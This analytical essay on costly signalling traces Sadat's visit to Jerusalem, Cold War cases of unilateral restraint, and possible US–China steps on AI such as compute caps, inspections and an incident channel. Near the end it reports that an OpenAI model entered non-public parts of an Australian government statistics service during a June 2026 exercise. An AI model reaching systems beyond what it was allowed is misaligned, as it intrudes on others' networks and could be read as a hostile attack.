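Sadat does not fit neatly into either of the theorists' two types. He had gone to war for Sinai and still wanted it back. Israelis needed to know whether he would seek more than Sinai. Peled's 1979 review of survey results, *Public Opinion in Israel*, traces their reluctance to return land to a deep fear that the Arabs' real aim was to destroy Israel.

Sadat addressed that fear by recognizing Israel. He signed nothing, but by speaking to the Knesset he treated Israel as a legitimate state. An Egyptian leader who only wanted Sinai was giving away a bargaining chip, but one who wanted to eliminate Israel would have been conceding the main point of the conflict and would have struggled to explain to his own people why they should fight again. The Israeli journalist Uri Avnery, quoted by Shoufani, wrote that Sadat had made all the sacrifices for the visit and Begin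 had made none.

Egypt also lost its allies over the visit. Sadat told the Knesset that he had consulted no other Arab head of state. The following month, amid Arab anger at his initiative, Egypt broke off relations with Syria, Iraq, Libya, Algeria and South Yemen, according to an Israeli news report in the CIA's files. If Egypt had been planning another war, it would have wanted Syria to tie down part of the Israeli army, as Syria had in 1973.

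Sadat lost his foreign minister over the trip. The State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* notes that Ismail Fahmy submitted his resignation in protest on 15 November. The trip also put Sadat in danger. Israel State Archives' *No More War* (2017) lists a memorandum from one of Begin's advisers, who feared for Sadat's safety while he prayed at the al-Aqsa mosque and wanted to limit the number of worshippers. About 10,000 soldiers, police and security staff guarded him. The historian Benny Morris, quoted by the Wilson Center, wrote that Israelis saw a man "willing to put his life on the line" for peace.

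A leader planning war might have accepted the consequences of the visit if it had given him a large military advantage, but it was a poor cover for an attack because it drew Israel's attention to Egypt. He would have had more reason to offer to visit and hope that Israel refused. Suppose an Israeli thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Sadat sincerely wanted peace. A sincere leader would certainly make the offer and go. A leader planning war would make the offer 80 per cent of the time, for the publicity, but would go only 10 per cent of the time. On these invented numbers, the offer raises the Israeli's estimate of the chance that Sadat was sincere only to 24 per cent, and the visit raises it to 71 per cent.

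What Sadat gave up is stronger evidence that he wanted peace than the risks he took. Berenji explains the trip with prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to escape a loss than to make a gain. Yitzhak Rabin, a former Israeli prime minister, thought that Egypt's economic problems and the deadlock over the Geneva peace conference had helped to push Sadat into it. A desperate leader may take risks whatever his aims, but desperation alone doesn't explain why a leader planning war would give up the allies he needed to fight it.

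### What Israelis believed before and after

In an interview published in Yediot Aharonot on 15 November, Israel's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, suggested that the visit might be a cover for military preparations. The defence minister, Ezer Weizman, reprimanded him for giving the interview without permission. Gur's suspicion was reasonable, because Egypt had deceived Israel only four years earlier. Alpher (2023) recalls in *We Downplayed the Signs of Peace, Then Downplayed the Signs of War* that the head of Israeli military intelligence was still calling war improbable when the 1973 attack began.

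Polls tracked the public's reaction. Peled reports a series of home interviews with Jewish adults in Israel's larger cities, with 500 to 600 people in each sample. One question was about Israel's general situation, and another was whether people believed that Egypt was "interested in peace":

| Survey dates | Israel's situation is "good" or "very good" | Believes Egypt is "interested in peace" |
|---|---|---|
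| 27–31 October 1977, before the offer | 22% | No figure |
| 9–11 November, as Israelis heard of the offer | 24% | No figure |
| 16–20 November, after the formal invitation | 44% | 82% |
| 21–23 November, after the speech | 55% | 94% |
| 18–19 January 1978, as talks broke down | 31% | 53% |

The polls can't show how much the whole episode changed belief in Egypt's intentions, because there is no figure from before the offer. Answers to the other question, about Israel's situation, suggest that much of the change came early. The share of people who thought the situation was good barely moved when Sadat made his offer, then rose by 20 percentage points by the survey of 16–20 November and by only 11 more after that. Sadat landed during that survey, but after most of its dates. People apparently responded more to the fact that he was coming than to what he said when he got there.

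The new trust was fragile. When Sadat broke off political talks in January, the share of Israelis who believed Egypt was interested in peace fell well below its level before the speech.

Trust also did not make most Israelis willing to give up all the land. JTA's *Majority of Israelis Opposed to Withdrawal from Occupied Territories* reports that 71 per cent of respondents to a poll taken just before the January talks broke down rejected total withdrawal in exchange for peace treaties. Some of them may have been thinking of the West Bank, but 72 per cent also wanted to keep Israeli sovereignty over the Rafah settlements, which were in Sinai. These results make it doubtful that Sadat converted public opinion "overnight" to leaving Sinai in return for peace, as Alpher, an Israeli intelligence officer at the time, writes.

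Israel's leaders were also divided. Just after Sadat left, the army's General Staff could not agree whether the visit was a brilliant ruse, according to the Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Sadat visit in Israel*. Gur said he had orders to get the units that looked after reserve stores ready for war. The head of military intelligence praised Sadat's speech but wondered whether the visit was a trick, while another general, Raphael Eitan, defended Sadat. The generals had to plan for the possibility that Sadat was lying, but on 24 November Begin and three senior ministers, who had met the Egyptian delegation, told the cabinet they believed the Egyptians genuinely wanted an agreement.

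### Had the two sides already made a deal?

Israel and Egypt had talked in secret before the visit. If they had already settled the terms of peace, the trip would have been a ceremony and revealed little about Sadat's intentions.

The main meeting took place in Morocco on 16 September 1977. The Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, arrived in disguise and spoke for four hours with Egypt's deputy prime minister, Hassan Tuhami, with King Hassan II present. The Center for Israel Education's *Dayan-Tuhami Meeting on September 16, 1977* (2014) contains a translated report by the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Tuhami said that Sadat was serious about peace, but that Begin first had to accept the principle of withdrawal from the occupied land. The king added that Sadat would shake Begin's hand only after receiving this commitment. When they discussed whether Begin would agree, Dayan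 replied, "Maybe yes. Maybe not." The two men agreed only to exchange peace proposals and meet again in two weeks.

Begin replied publicly to Sadat's November offer by saying that Israel would negotiate without preconditions. So Sadat went to Jerusalem without the promise his envoy had demanded two months before, and he does not seem to have won it there either. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, the American ambassador reported that Sadat was elated by the trip but implied that the talks had covered mostly generalities.

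Dayan and Tuhami did not meet again until December, after Sadat's visit. Israel State Archives' *Israel and Egypt open peace talks in Marrakesh, December 1977* calls this meeting the first attempt at real negotiations between the two countries. Dayan proposed keeping the Israeli settlements in Sinai, and Tuhami said they could not stay. At dinner Dayan told the king he was sad because he saw no progress in the Egyptian position.

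The secret contacts still made the visit easier. They gave Sadat reason to expect a serious hearing, and they gave Begin and Dayan evidence about Egypt before the public had any. But secret talks could not persuade Israeli voters, who did not know about them. Dayan had warned Tuhami that no Israeli leader could agree to withdraw without the Knesset's approval. In 1973, according to Alpher, Dayan and the prime minister, Golda Meir, had put off an Egyptian proposal until after an election. By going to Jerusalem, Sadat could also reach the voters and Knesset members who limited what Israel's leaders could concede.

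### The treaty and its price

The visit alone did not produce a peace agreement. After months of deadlock, US President Jimmy Carter brought Sadat and Begin to Camp David, his retreat in Maryland. They reached the Camp David Accords on 17 September 1978, after 12 days of talks. A treaty took six more months of intense American-led negotiation, according to Gallup.

Israeli opinion on giving up land had shifted by then. Shortly before the summit, the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily Cable* (1978) reported a telephone poll in which more than 60 per cent of Israelis said they would return some of the West Bank if this led to an agreement with Egypt. After the summit, Peled found that 70 per cent supported evacuating the Sinai settlements. In January, most Israelis had opposed giving up the Rafah settlements, although the questions differed. Israelis seem to have accepted the concession once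 they could see what they would get in return.

In the treaty of March 1979, Israel agreed to return all of Sinai, and Egypt agreed to establish normal relations and limit its forces there. Sadat had told the Knesset that he did not want a separate peace, but the treaty was one, and the Palestinians did not get a state.

Other Arab governments punished Egypt for making peace with Israel. The Arab League suspended Egypt's membership in 1979, moved its headquarters from Cairo to Tunis and did not readmit Egypt for ten years. On 6 October 1981 Islamist soldiers shot Sadat dead at a military parade in Cairo. They hated the peace treaty, but they also wanted an Islamic state and were angry about his mass arrests of opponents.

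His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the treaty. By then Israel did not have to rely on Sadat's personal goodwill, because an attacking Egyptian army would have had to cross a largely demilitarised Sinai. Nor did peace depend on warm relations. In a survey described in the BESA Center's *Israeli Attitudes Towards Egypt 40 Years After Sadat's Visit*, only 14 per cent of Israelis called Egypt's attitude friendly and 68 per cent called it lukewarm. Even so, 82 per cent of voters for Likud, Begin's old party, thought the treaty had made Israel safer.

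### What a gesture can do that an arms cut cannot

By recognising Israel, Sadat directly addressed Israelis' belief that Egypt wanted to destroy their country. A political gesture like this can show what a state is willing to accept. An arms cut, such as withdrawing tanks from the Suez Canal in 1977, would have made an Egyptian attack harder, but Israelis could still have believed that Egypt was waiting for a better moment to destroy their country.

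A gesture can also be easier to check than a military withdrawal. Israelis could watch Sadat's arrival on television, whereas nine months after Gorbachev promised to withdraw tanks, American analysts were still working out where they had gone. The visit also did not weaken Egypt's defences, so Sadat could make it without first trusting Israel to show military restraint.

The weakness of such a gesture is that it leaves the army in place, which is why Gur could keep preparing for war after Sadat went home. The two leaders seem to have understood this, because Sadat privately told Begin in Jerusalem he was willing to demilitarise most of Sinai. The treaty later turned that kind of assurance into limits Israel could check.

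Repeating a gesture may also add little. When Sadat returned to Israel in 1979 to visit Beersheba, Peled found no discernible effect on public opinion. By then Sadat had recognised Israel and lost his Arab allies, so Israelis learned little new from a second visit.

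## What happened when a rival did not reciprocate?

In four Cold War cases, one superpower held back and the other did not follow. The state that held back usually lost little because it had given up something it could spare, but for the same reason, its step did little to change its rival's mind. The most serious case came after the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons while secretly building the largest germ-warfare programme in the world.

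| Step | Size | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troop cuts, 1955–60 | Nearly 2 million troops by 1958, and another 1.2 million announced in 1960 | American officials did not think better of Soviet aims, and the West built up its forces in 1961 |
| American missile ceiling, from 1967 | No more than about 1,000 intercontinental missiles | The Soviet Union built up to 1,600 |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | The whole offensive programme | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own |
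| Soviet nuclear test moratorium, August 1985 to February 1987 | All nuclear tests | The United States carried out at least 23 |

A rival's failure to reciprocate has four common explanations. The rival may be greedy, may not have noticed the restraint, may think the other side acted only for its own benefit, or may be unable to verify the step. The state that moved first needs to know which explanation is right, because more concessions to a greedy rival would be dangerous, but a rival that merely doubts a step might respond to an inspection or to a step that requires a greater sacrifice.

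### Khrushchev's troop cuts

The Soviet Union began cutting its army in 1955. In January 1958 it announced a further cut of 300,000 troops, which brought the total reduction to nearly 2 million, according to *This Day In History*. Nearly 60,000 of the 300,000 were to come from Hungary and East Germany. But close to 3 million Soviet troops remained, according to RallyPoint's *Soviet Union announces troop reduction*.

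Khrushchev proposed cutting another 1 to 1.5 million troops, whatever the West did, in a note to his colleagues, *Khrushchev Memorandum to CC CPSU Presidium* (1959). Soviet rockets could now "virtually shatter the world", so he saw no sense in also paying for a huge army. A cut would save money and raise Soviet prestige. If Western countries kept their large armies, the expense would slow their economies and help the Soviet Union overtake them.

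American officials had no access to this note, but Bowen found that they too attributed the January 1960 cut to Soviet reliance on missiles. They did not doubt the cut, but they correctly saw it as self-serving. Khrushchev was not necessarily greedy. He also wrote that the Soviet Union was not preparing to attack anyone, and that its army scared even honest Westerners who wanted disarmament. But a state would have gained by replacing soldiers with missiles whether or not it was greedy, so the cut was weak evidence of his aims.

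Khrushchev judged that he lost nothing when the West did not match his troop cut. He had planned to spread the cut over up to two years and watch how events developed. On 8 July 1961 he suspended it, saying that the Western build-up over Berlin had "compelled" him to, according to Real Time 1960s' *Tough talk from Khrushchev*.

### The American missile ceiling

The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, but the Soviet Union kept adding them. An officer interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* recalled that the United States stopped at 1,000 intercontinental missiles and 40 missile submarines, while the Soviet Union went on to 1,600 missiles and 62 submarines.

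Soviet planners could count American launchers from satellites, so they almost certainly knew about the ceiling. But they had little reason to see it as restraint. The United States had been well ahead until the mid-1960s, and in 1970 it began deploying missiles with several separately targeted warheads. A thousand missiles with three warheads each can hit more targets than 1,600 with one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, who remembered a struggle for superiority in which his side still lagged in missile quality, multiple warheads and naval forces.

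Some evidence also points to Soviet greed. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that massive military programmes would continue despite better relations with Washington, and would allow a much more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. But he was answering colleagues who opposed better relations, so he may have exaggerated his ambitions to win them over.

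Another problem is that all four explanations treat the rival as a single decision-maker. According to Danilevich, Brezhnev hated thinking about nuclear weapons and let his defence minister decide what forces the country needed, so reassuring Brezhnev might not have slowed the build-up. American restraint also could not remove the Soviet General Staff's fear of war with China. The General Staff was preparing for that possibility, and held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West.

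James Schlesinger, who later became Secretary of Defense, argued that national history and organisational habits shaped both arsenals, and he criticised American analysts for overlooking these influences (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). He believed the memory of Pearl Harbor had driven the United States to build bombers and missiles to close gaps that did not exist.

Because of the ceiling, the United States lost its lead in launchers, but it did not immediately lose its overall position. In 1977, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the Soviet build-up had not yet shifted the strategic balance, according to NZPA's *Soviet defence build-up 'may mislead leaders'*. He thought the situation could become serious within five years if the trend continued.

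### The germ weapons that Moscow hid

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years and converted its facilities. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, but the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, records that the two superpowers then dropped on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

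At the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven plants were kept ready, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian, used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more effective as weapons. Western governments learned the scale of this work only after the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain in 1989.

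Soviet leaders knew about Nixon's decision, but it was hard for them to check that the Americans had carried it out. Journalists watched the Americans dispose of their weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. A visitor could confirm that work had stopped in one building, but not that it hadn't moved elsewhere. Soviet security officers told their own scientists that the American programme continued. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false, but did not necessarily tell the people below them.

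The United States made matters worse by lying to Moscow about American chemical and biological weapons. The FBI and the US Army had been doing this since 1965, and even after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that a secret germ programme continued. Officials stopped the operation in mid-1971.

Accounts differ on how much damage this did. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes a history in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested that the deception may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, because false reports might have enlarged one part of a programme that Moscow would have built anyway.

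Nixon's step also gave up little, which weakened it as a signal because a greedy United States might have done the same. His government thought biological weapons had little military use, and it kept its nuclear arsenal. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that he also wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring germ weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones.

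The American renunciation of germ weapons might still have worked. The Soviet programme had achieved little in the 1960s, and according to one of its scientists, the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas thinks the American decision may have encouraged officers who saw no need for such weapons. The programme revived partly because the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to rebuild Soviet genetics, which had suffered for decades because Stalin and Khrushchev backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would refuse to fund ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. He and Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare, argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons.

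Fear of American science helps explain why the Soviet germ weapons programme grew, but it does little to explain the secrecy. A state that wants to deter an attack has to let its rival know that it can retaliate. By hiding its germ weapons, the Soviet Union gave up their deterrent value and gained the chance to surprise an enemy that had no defence. Its leaders could have had mutual restraint but chose to exploit American restraint. Greed best explains the cheating, although scientists' ambitions and false intelligence also contributed.

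The lack of inspections made the cheating easy. With a hypothetical 5 per cent risk of exposure each year, a cheating state would have had about an even chance of hiding its programme for the 14 years from 1975 to 1989. A greedy state could accept those odds, so the Soviet signature revealed almost nothing about Soviet intentions.

Exposure did not end the Soviet biological weapons programme quickly either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised it with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes documents that show the Soviet leadership debating the cover-up. Gorbachev's tank withdrawals had just helped to reassure the West, so good conduct over one kind of weapon did not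 guarantee good conduct over another. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to stop, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

The United States lost the ability to retaliate with germs, but it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Soviet germ weapons could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, so the danger fell mainly on their likely targets, Europe and China. Zilinskas judges that NATO countries were poorly prepared, but keeping an American stockpile would not have helped them learn which diseases to prepare for. The more serious mistake was to accept a treaty without inspections and then treat it as protection. The treaty did later give London and Washington grounds to demand that Moscow close the programme.

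### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times. In December 1986 senior Soviet officials counted 23 American tests since the halt began, according to the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). The Soviet government then announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987, and it did so that February.

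Washington had plainly noticed the moratorium, and its public objection was partly about verification. In a December 1985 statement held by the Reagan Library (1985), the White House said that better verification had to come before any limits on testing, and it invited Soviet experts to measure the size of an American explosion with their own instruments. But better verification would probably not have been enough. When Gorbachev extended the halt in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). The United States wanted to keep testing to make sure its weapons worked. A greedy or a security-seeking state could have given that reason, so the refusal is weak evidence of which type the United States was.

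The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* reported that Western diplomats also suspected Gorbachev of appealing to public opinion instead of trying to persuade Washington. They were at least partly right. In their secret proposal, the Soviet officials stressed the moratorium's political value. They even chose to announce its end at the end of the week, when the Western media covered world events most fully.

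The moratorium was still riskier than Khrushchev's troop cuts, because the Americans went on improving their weapons while Gorbachev gave up about a year and a half of testing. In August 1986 he acknowledged "justified" alarm among Soviet citizens, and American analysts writing in FBIS Trends (1986) thought he was also trying to reassure his armed forces. Soviet officials later warned that more restraint might harm Soviet security. They planned to return only to the earlier rate of tests, to keep the goodwill they had won, and offered to stop again whenever the Americans did. This was close to the measured response that Osgood recommended.

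Some writers on conflict resolution argue that the moratorium helped later by bringing the two governments back to serious talks, which led to the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. The evidence for this is thin. Reagan offered missile cuts in February 1986, but the Nuclear Museum describes the offer as his reply to Gorbachev's separate plan, published in January, for abolishing nuclear weapons. In September 1987 the two sides agreed to begin full negotiations on ending nuclear tests. By then the Soviet Union had resumed testing and carried out 16 explosions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. Both governments said that verification would be essential, as Reagan had long insisted. The moratorium did not secure a test ban, though it may have kept attention on the idea.

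### Did the Soviet Union build whatever America did?

An officer in *Engineer Memoirs* remembered Harold Brown saying of the missile build-up that the Soviets built when America did and built even more when America cut. In Columbia Magazine's *To Deter and Protect* (2013), Brown recalled that the Soviets had kept adding nuclear forces during the détente of the Nixon years.

The missile and germ-weapon cases support Brown. But Khrushchev cut his army and Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing without waiting for the United States, and in 1963 the two sides exchanged several conciliatory steps. Brown's lesson fits Brezhnev's government, under which generals largely decided what to build, better than it fits the governments before and after. Interviews with former Soviet planners, which Zilinskas cites, suggest that most of their technical advances were reactions to American weapons or copies of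 them. American weapons-building seems to have influenced Moscow more than American restraint did.

Brown himself thought the Soviets could be restrained, and he sought limits that bound both sides while continuing to build weapons. In 1979 he defended SALT II, a proposed treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, by arguing that the Soviets could have nearly a third more strategic systems without it, according to NZPA's *'Pact will save cash'*. In his annual report for 1980, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II*, he said that careful agreements could reduce suspicion and encourage further restraint. During the same period he reversed a fall in military spending and championed new weapons such as stealth aircraft, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (2017) notes.

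Nobody can know how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built if the United States had built more than 1,000. It might have stopped at 1,600 anyway, or it might have built more. If Brown was right that American choices made no difference, the American ceiling did not cause the Soviet build-up, and another 600 American missiles would not have prevented it.

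## What could a state do in AI that would reassure a rival?

A state could best reassure its rival by opening its data centres to inspection, capping its own computing power or giving up AI weapons it could have built, because a greedy state would be reluctant to do any of these. The United States and China have so far chosen steps that require much less sacrifice: joint statements about human control, a series of talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These may prevent accidents, but a greedy state would have agreed to nearly all of them.

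### The first attempt to sort the steps

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, was the first systematic attempt to apply the theory of costly signals to AI. It gives AI examples of each of the four kinds of cost that Quek had described. A government ties its hands when it publishes an AI policy, votes for one in an international body or promises to test its models. It sinks costs when it builds testing facilities or sets up a licensing system for algorithms. It incurs installment costs when it continues to verify AI systems and account for how data centres use their chips. Research into models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost, which the state may partly recover later.

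CSET defined a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it breaks its word. This definition doesn't settle whether a greedy state would be just as willing to send the signal. Licensing is about as burdensome for a greedy state as for any other, and a greedy government may value it more, since licences give it power over the companies that build the models. Testing facilities have a similar weakness, because a state that planned to use AI against its rival would also want to know that the AI worked. Chip accounting is more promising if the rival can see the accounts, since a state with a secret military project has more to hide.

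Patell and Guest later used the same four categories but were less hopeful. They argue that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may look trivial once AI has made that state far more powerful. In the earlier example, a penalty of 9 for breaking a pledge restrains a greedy state that would gain 8 by breaking it. If a breakthrough raises the gain to 80, the state will break the pledge, and a rival that expects the breakthrough will distrust the pledge from the start.

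Patell and Guest also doubt that audience costs would be high. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little need for their goodwill. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible to abuse such a lead.

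### Ten steps and what they cost

The steps below are ordered roughly by how much a state gives up in taking them, from least to most. The list leaves out shared safety research and slowdowns by companies, which raise separate questions.

| Step | What it could show | Main cost to the sender | Would a greedy state do it? | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on human control | Limits on use | Almost nothing | Yes | Hardly at all, because command systems are secret |
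| Incident notification | Care | Secrecy, since each notice exposes a failure | Usually, because it also fears an accidental war | Compare notices with the incidents it detects |
| Published military AI rules | Limits on use | Some freedom of action | Yes, if the rules are vague | Compare the rules with weapons purchases, exercises and conduct in war |
| Domestic safety law | Care | Money and delay for companies | Often, especially if the law exempts military projects | Read the law and follow its enforcement |
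| Outside evaluators | Care | Time before release and some secrecy | Yes, for commercial models | Study the results and question the evaluators |
| Disclosure of large training runs | Speed | Secrecy about plans and progress | Less readily, if it hopes to surprise its rival | Compare disclosures with electricity use and chip purchases |
| Limits on offensive cyber or nuclear-command uses | Limits on use | A military capability | Not if it meant to keep the promise | Very difficult, because software is easy to hide |
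| Data centre inspection | Speed, and perhaps use | Money, and commercial and military secrets | Perhaps, at sites it has chosen | Directly, at declared sites |
| Compute cap | Speed | Capability and time | Only if it could evade the cap or expected to gain from it | Count chips, monitor electricity and inspect |
| Eased chip controls | Willingness to let the rival catch up | Part of the sender's lead | Not if it wanted dominance, unless it had a commercial motive | Receive and test the chips |

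Several easy steps could together persuade a rival if they were independent of one another. The receiver in the earlier example puts the chance that the sender is security-seeking at 40 per cent and needs 60 per cent before it will cooperate. If a greedy state is 80 per cent as likely as a security-seeking one to take each step, three steps raise the estimate to 57 per cent and four raise it to 62. But a greedy state that wanted to look harmless would probably take all four, so the later steps would add very little to the evidence from the first.

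Military rules are more informative when they are precise enough for a rival to notice a breach. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A rival cannot observe whether a level of judgement is appropriate. It could more easily detect that a state had broken a ban on one kind of weapon, because a wreck recovered from a battlefield might prove it.

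A domestic safety law mainly shows that a government is careful, which could reassure a rival that fears a foreign company will lose control of its models. But the law is poor evidence of peaceful aims, because a greedy state also wants models that obey it. Such a law may also leave out the projects a rival fears most. For example, China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public, but not models that an institution develops solely for its own use.

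Outside evaluators can test only the models they receive, which may not be the most capable ones. Beijing and Washington also have little reason to trust evaluators from the rival country. A joint team would be more credible, but each side's members would learn about the other country's models.

A state that announces large training runs in advance gives up the chance to surprise its rival with them. But a greedy state could announce nine runs truthfully and hide the tenth. A record of honest announcements is therefore convincing only if the rival would probably have noticed a hidden run.

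A state could promise to keep AI out of its own nuclear launch decisions, or never to use AI against its rival's nuclear command system. Peaceful and aggressive states alike give up little by making the first promise. The second gives up much more, because an aggressor might want to disable that system before attacking. It is the closest AI equivalent to Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks and river-crossing units, but it is harder to verify, because a state that publicly deleted a cyberweapon could keep a copy, while tanks are hard to hide.

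Inspection would be more convincing, but the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that states would accept it. In their contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and few other uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors trying to tell them apart would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. A security-seeking state might refuse inspection for that reason alone, so a refusal would not prove that a state is greedy.

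Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise. Its members might agree on watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. If the scheme worked, rivals could again recognise preparations for attack, which Jervis thought was the condition most helpful to peaceful states. But a greedy state would gain by running a military system on civilian hardware, so the cartel would still need a way to detect cheating.

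A state that caps its compute gives up capability, but the sacrifice shrinks as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, then after three years the state could train a model within its cap that would have required eight times as much compute when the cap began.

Loosening chip export controls, which mainly the United States can do, is the easiest step to check because the rival receives the chips. It also strengthens the rival directly, which a state intent on dominance would normally avoid. But a government might allow the sales for revenue, or to keep foreign companies dependent on its suppliers, so Beijing could reasonably attribute them to commercial motives instead of goodwill.

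### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In their first agreement on AI and weapons, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The shared statement is clear, but it is weak evidence of either side's aims. It required no new commitment from the United States, which had already adopted a similar policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It also leaves each side free to use AI to find the other's missiles or attack its command network, and it provides no means of checking compliance.

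Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except in what they call the technology. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differed in substance:

| | American account | Chinese account |
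|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Date of the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Safety rules, Shenzhen | Trump said the two leaders had agreed to draw up rules together | Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI risks, with no mention of agreed rules |
| Military AI, Shenzhen | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | No mention |

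Trump made his statement at a news conference the following day, which the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *Trump Says He and Xi Agreed on Joint AI Safety Measures* (2026). The Chinese account is Yang and Wang's *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But in Yang and Wang's account, Xi spoke of artificial intelligence in Shenzhen, and only Trump spoke of super intelligence. The choice of name may be a matter of taste, but it could matter in a binding agreement, since a rule about "super intelligence" might not cover a simple program that picks targets.

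The military understanding is also vague. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). An automatic missile defence system might break the first rule but not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

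Xi may have accepted the military understanding in private. But a leader faces an audience cost only for breaking a promise the audience knows about, and Beijing's account of the meeting contains no such promise. The understanding is therefore even weaker evidence than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. American and Chinese teams had apparently held an earlier exchange on AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no date for the next one. They do not seem to have announced a separate session after that. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the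 dialogue, so officials may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. Alternatively, they may have met without publicity.

The dialogue's aims are modest. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. China's public summary did not list these topics. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

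The two governments also disagree about where such talks should lead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

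The incident channel is the most promising of these measures, because repeated use could give each side a record of the other's honesty. A channel might be needed for incidents like one at OpenAI, which said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack.

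A prompt warning from Washington could help, but a government that had ordered the intrusion might send the same warning as cover. Beijing would have more reason to believe it if earlier American notices had proved accurate, especially notices of failures that China would not otherwise have discovered. The United States would have given up some secrecy by sending each of those.

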